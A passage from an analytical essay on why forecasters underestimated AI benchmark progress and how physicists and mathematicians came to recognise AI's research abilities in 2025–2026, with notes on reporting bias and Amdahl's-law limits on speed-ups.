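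ln(s / (1 − s)),

rise in a straight line when scores follow a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. Starting from −2.60 in August 2021, the four forecasts correspond to −1.93, −1.32, −0.80 and 0.08, which is a fairly steady rise of about 0.7 a year. In other words, the forecasters expected the early part of an S-curve. The actual results were 0.01 in 2022 and 0.83 in 2023. The score rose about four times as fast as they expected in the first year, when Minerva appeared, and only slightly faster than they expected in the second. They had the right kind of curve but missed one large jump.

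A better version of the straight-line explanation is that people rely on an old growth rate. This fits the 2026 forecasts of time horizons and the 2025 forecasts of company revenue. Many respondents in 2025 assumed revenue would grow two- to threefold a year, but it grew nearly fivefold. Starting values may also have lowered forecasts. Hypermind displayed current scores, and one participant thought this would pull less informed forecasters towards them. Some respondents in the 2025 survey reasoned from a SWE-bench Verified score that predated o3.

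Forecasters' explanations and a researcher's recollection also give direct evidence that people thought models lacked abilities. On Cybench, the benchmark where the 2025 forecasters did worst, many of those who explained their forecasts said that the tasks were hard instead of extrapolating from earlier scores. On OSWorld, pessimists argued that models were bad at interpreting images, but didn't realize that models could do many of the tasks without looking at the screen. In Castelvecchi (2026), *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, the OpenAI mathematician Sébastien Bubeck recalls that a year earlier people suspected that language models could never go beyond their training data.

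The mathematician Daniel Litt gave a careful version of this argument in July 2025, after AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad. He asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not" (Willison, 2025). He suspected that models still had trouble with long contexts, long-term planning and consistency, and that research offered too little training data and no clear reward. But he also wrote that some or all of these obstacles might soon disappear. The proof came 16 months later, but Alpöge guided Claude for months, so it does not show that all the obstacles had gone.

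Forecasters who judge that an ability is missing are sometimes right. The pessimists would have been right about image classifiers in 2022, and most of the agents' failures in the shadow evaluations came from poor judgment. On balance, a belief that models lacked an ability best fits the forecasting errors on Cybench, OSWorld and the Olympiad, while reliance on an old growth rate fits those on time horizons and revenue. However, the reasons come from only a few dozen respondents, and many gave none. Some also expected low reported scores on Cybench for a reason unrelated to ability: companies would not want to advertise their models' hacking skills.

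Future surveys could separate the explanations by asking each person for two numbers, what the recent trend implies and what they expect. If the first number is too low, the person has misjudged the trend, and if only the second is, they understood the trend but didn't expect it to continue.

### What physicists noticed

Most formal forecasts come from people who follow AI closely. For scientists in other fields, the evidence is mainly personal accounts, which often don't distinguish a better model from better tools or a change in how the scientist works.

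In about May 2026, Suvrat Raju gave a leading AI model a physics problem that he had solved but never published. Kagan-Kans reports that the model got it wrong but did better than Raju expected. 任平生 (2026), in an article on the Chinese site Huxiu, adds that it found the answer after a few hints. This led Raju to collect the problems that became TheoPhysEval. When he saw the final scores in the autumn, he slept badly for a couple of nights out of astonishment, excitement and fear.

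Raju therefore changed his mind at least twice. In May he learned that a model was more able than he had thought. Older models may already have had the same ability, but nobody has tried the problem on them to find out when it first appeared. In the autumn he was reacting mostly to a new model, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September. The conditions had also changed. GPT-6 Astra could write and run programs, while the accounts of the first test do not describe the model's tools.

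Other theorists Kagan-Kans interviewed in November described changes in their work. Juan Maldacena said that he used AI to search the literature and do some calculations, and that more and more physicists found it helpful for calculations that used to be too long. Andreas Karch kept agents running around the clock and had GPT-6 Astra check one of his old papers each day. Karch has a free subscription from OpenAI, so cost does not limit his use as it might other people's.

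Matthew Schwartz of Harvard uses agents even more heavily. In an earlier essay, Anthropic's *Vibe physics*, he describes guiding Claude through a calculation and suggests that language models might need to "go to graduate school" before they attempt a PhD. By October he was running many agents. Both the models and his use of them had changed, and his account isn't enough to separate their effects.

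Kagan-Kans also mentions a Turkish physicist who reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had recreated the core of his PhD thesis in 10 hours. The thesis had taken him a year and 500 pages of hand calculation. This is a weak test, because the thesis or papers based on it may have been in Claude's training data. Raju's problem avoided this weakness because it was unpublished.

The clearest documented case of late recognition involves readers of benchmark results. John Sous recalls in *Is Physics Dead?* that low scores made physics look safe for a while, even though he and others had seen models perform astonishing feats of reasoning. He had also seen them drift, contradict themselves and forget earlier work within a research project. GPT-5.6 Sol was in use by June 2026, but the audit that corrected its low scores appeared in September, so anyone who relied on those scores could have been about three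 months behind.

### What mathematicians and computer scientists noticed

Mathematicians describe similar moments, some of them much earlier. In 2025 Ken Ono took part in a meeting where 30 mathematicians tried to write problems that OpenAI's o4-mini could not solve. Scientific American reports that Ono gave the model a problem that experts in his field would recognize as an open question, at about the level of a good PhD problem, and watched it work out a solution in ten minutes.

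Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote in September 2025 that GPT-5 had helped him with a proof about quantum computing. In the passage that Willison quotes, the model made a mistake, Aaronson explained how he knew it was wrong, and they went back and forth until it gave him something useful. He thought it almost certainly could not write a whole research paper that was correct and good. A standard benchmark, which gives the model one prompt and no feedback, would have recorded only the initial failure.

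In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) called October 6, 2026, when OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results, one of the biggest days in the history of mathematics. One of the results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She found the paper with the proof impossible to read without AI help and used GPT-6 Astra to piece together its claims, but she thought mathematicians had a lot to learn from it.

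The computer scientist Omer Reingold joked that he had said nothing about Navier–Stokes because he had never worked on it, but "when they came for RL vs. L I realized that things are serious." RL versus L is a question in Reingold's own field about whether random choices help a computer with very little memory. If his joke is typical, scientists change their minds when AI reaches their specialty, so opinion across a whole discipline would take much longer to shift than any one member's.

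| Person | Date | What happened | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ken Ono | 2025 | o4-mini solved a research problem in ten minutes | the model |
| Scott Aaronson | September 2025 | GPT-5 helped with a proof after corrections | the model and his use of it |
| Suvrat Raju | May 2026 | a model nearly solved an unpublished problem | the model |
| Omer Reingold | October 2026 | AI settled a question in his own field | the model, and how close its results came to his work |
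| Suvrat Raju | October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 problems | the model and probably its tools |
| Andreas Karch | November 2026 | he had agents running day and night | the model, its tools and his use of them |

Even people who had already changed their minds could not say when the next advance would come. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson recounts being asked at a dinner on November 19 whether an AI proof of the hypothesis was still several years away. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things anymore, since AI had already made progress on the problem. He woke up the next morning to news of the proof.

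In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), Aaronson recalls that twenty years earlier even his most skeptical colleagues would have said that an AI solving a Millennium Problem was a reason to panic. He complains that some people now deny that they ever doubted AI could do it, and choose a new test. This is a good reason to write predictions down, though moving to a harder test is legitimate if the old one turns out not to measure what people cared about.

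### Who writes about being surprised

These accounts can't show when scientists in general changed their minds. A physicist who expected rapid progress, or who tried a model and found it useless, has less reason to publish an account than one who was surprised. If a fifth of physicists were surprised and they were ten times as likely as the others to publish an account, 71% of the accounts would describe surprise. Readers then pass on the most dramatic parts. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, introduced Raju's own story of the test as its most remarkable part. Some of the witnesses also have ties to AI companies. Bubeck, for example, works at OpenAI.

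Journalists date the change to the middle of 2026. *The summer AI ate math* (Howlett, 2026) places it in the summer, and Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes a sudden shift that mathematicians met with grief and anger. But Ono and Aaronson had reported striking results a year earlier, which suggests that journalists were responding to the famous solved problems rather than to the first useful models.

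A survey of scientists would be better evidence, but the existing ones serve other purposes. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same panel repeatedly, so it can date changes of mind, but the panel is made up of AI experts and forecasters rather than physicists. A survey of theoretical computer scientists, open in December 2026, was about how FOCS, one of their two main conferences, should adapt to AI. Aaronson advertised it above a guest essay, Braverman (2026), *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, which describes researchers as fascinated and uneasy. A useful survey would record when a random sample of scientists first used AI for a real calculation, which model they used, and what they had expected.

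Records of behavior avoid some of these problems. 任平生 reports that submissions in theoretical high-energy physics to the main preprint server rose by about 30% in 2026, after 20 years in which annual growth never exceeded 8%. This suggests that many physicists changed how they worked within a year, although the number of submissions does not measure the quality of the papers.

### What benchmark forecasts imply for practice

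People who expect AI to change science quickly often rely on benchmark forecasts. Critics reply that high scores exaggerate practical effects, while others think the scores still understate what models can do.

The best evidence that scores exaggerate practical effects is the pair of shadow evaluations in which authors rejected the agents' papers. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan add a general argument based on Amdahl's law, which describes how much a whole process speeds up when only part of it does. If a share f of the work becomes k times as fast, the whole becomes

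1 / (1 − f + f/k)

times as fast. Suppose a physicist spends 40% of a project on calculations, and AI does the ones it can solve 100 times as fast. If AI can solve 60% of the calculations, f is 0.24 and the project goes 1.3 times as fast. If AI can solve 98%, f is 0.39 and the project goes 1.6 times as fast. A rise that takes a benchmark from middling scores to saturation would shorten this project by only about a fifth.

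This simple version leaves out the time spent checking answers. If a physicist can't tell which 40% of the answers are wrong, a model that scores 60% may save no time, and most of the benefit would come once the model becomes reliable. The share f can also change. Maldacena's remark about calculations that used to be too long suggests that physicists will take on projects that involve more calculation, which would raise the speed-up.

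Automatically graded tests can also miss what makes work usable. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an experiment in which reviewers judged whether agents' code was good enough to add to a software project without substantial extra work. They checked for failures of the main function and for other problems, such as missing documentation and code that is hard to maintain. Code can pass the automatic tests for its main function and still need hours of repair. Theoretical results can also be far from practical use. Aaronson knew of no direct practical implications of the October results, though he expected some to follow once people understood the ideas.

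The physics audit by Ansari and colleagues is the strongest evidence that scores understate ability. Standard tests also leave out the help a scientist would normally give. Raju's first model needed a few hints, and GPT-5 needed Aaronson's corrections. Chandra and colleagues believe such feedback would substantially improve even the weakest agents they tested, but they did not measure the effect.

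The revenue forecasts fit the critics' case less well. The median forecast in the 2025 survey was that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together earn $16 billion a year by December, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The forecasters started from an outdated figure, but even if they had started from the correct one and assumed that revenue would triple each year, they would have predicted only $19.2 billion. People who were roughly right about benchmarks underestimated how much customers would pay for AI. They also overestimated public concern. The median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

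Revenue measures what customers will pay across the whole economy and is a poor measure of how fast physics advances. The two cases are also compatible, because a benchmark score can understate how well a model calculates, while calculation takes up only part of a scientist's time. The main disagreement is over how large that part is and how quickly AI will take over the rest. Time records from research groups before and after they adopt AI would help settle this, particularly if the groups also recorded abandoned projects and hours spent checking AI's work.
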